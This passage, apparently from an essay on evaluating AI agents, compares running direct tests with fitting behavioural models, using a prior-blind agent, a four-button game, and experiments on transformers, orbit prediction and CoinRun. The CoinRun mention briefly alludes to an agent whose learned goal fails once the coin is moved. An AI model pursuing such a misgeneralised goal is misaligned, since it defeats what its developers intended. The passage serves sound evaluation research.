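If an evaluator already suspects that an agent ignores the prior, testing for this directly is quicker than fitting a model. With a prior of one in ten, the ideal reasoner always names B, while the prior-blind agent names A on 38 percent of trials. If neither makes random errors, ten trials have a 99 percent chance of revealing that the agent ignores the prior.

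Breaking down the errors can also be enough. At a prior of 0.4, an evaluator could look only at trials with four Ns and see that the agent keeps naming A. Neither method requires the logit to be right, and the results are easier to explain than a fitted weight. In the four-button game, a breakdown of losses revealed the main finding before anyone fitted a model.

Direct tests also found the failures in the experiments on transformers, orbits and CoinRun. Researchers gave the transformers new tasks, had the orbit model predict forces, and moved the coin. These tests were easy to run, but someone had to think of them. A fitted model can help evaluators choose tests by showing which parameters the existing trials leave undetermined. They can then calculate where the remaining explanations' predictions differ most and run a few trials there.

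A fit is more useful when a direct test is impossible. A developer choosing between two training plans cannot test the resulting systems because neither exists yet. If the parameters of a model fitted to earlier training runs, like those of Wurgaft and colleagues or Brown and Young, hold for the new runs, the model can predict how each system would behave.
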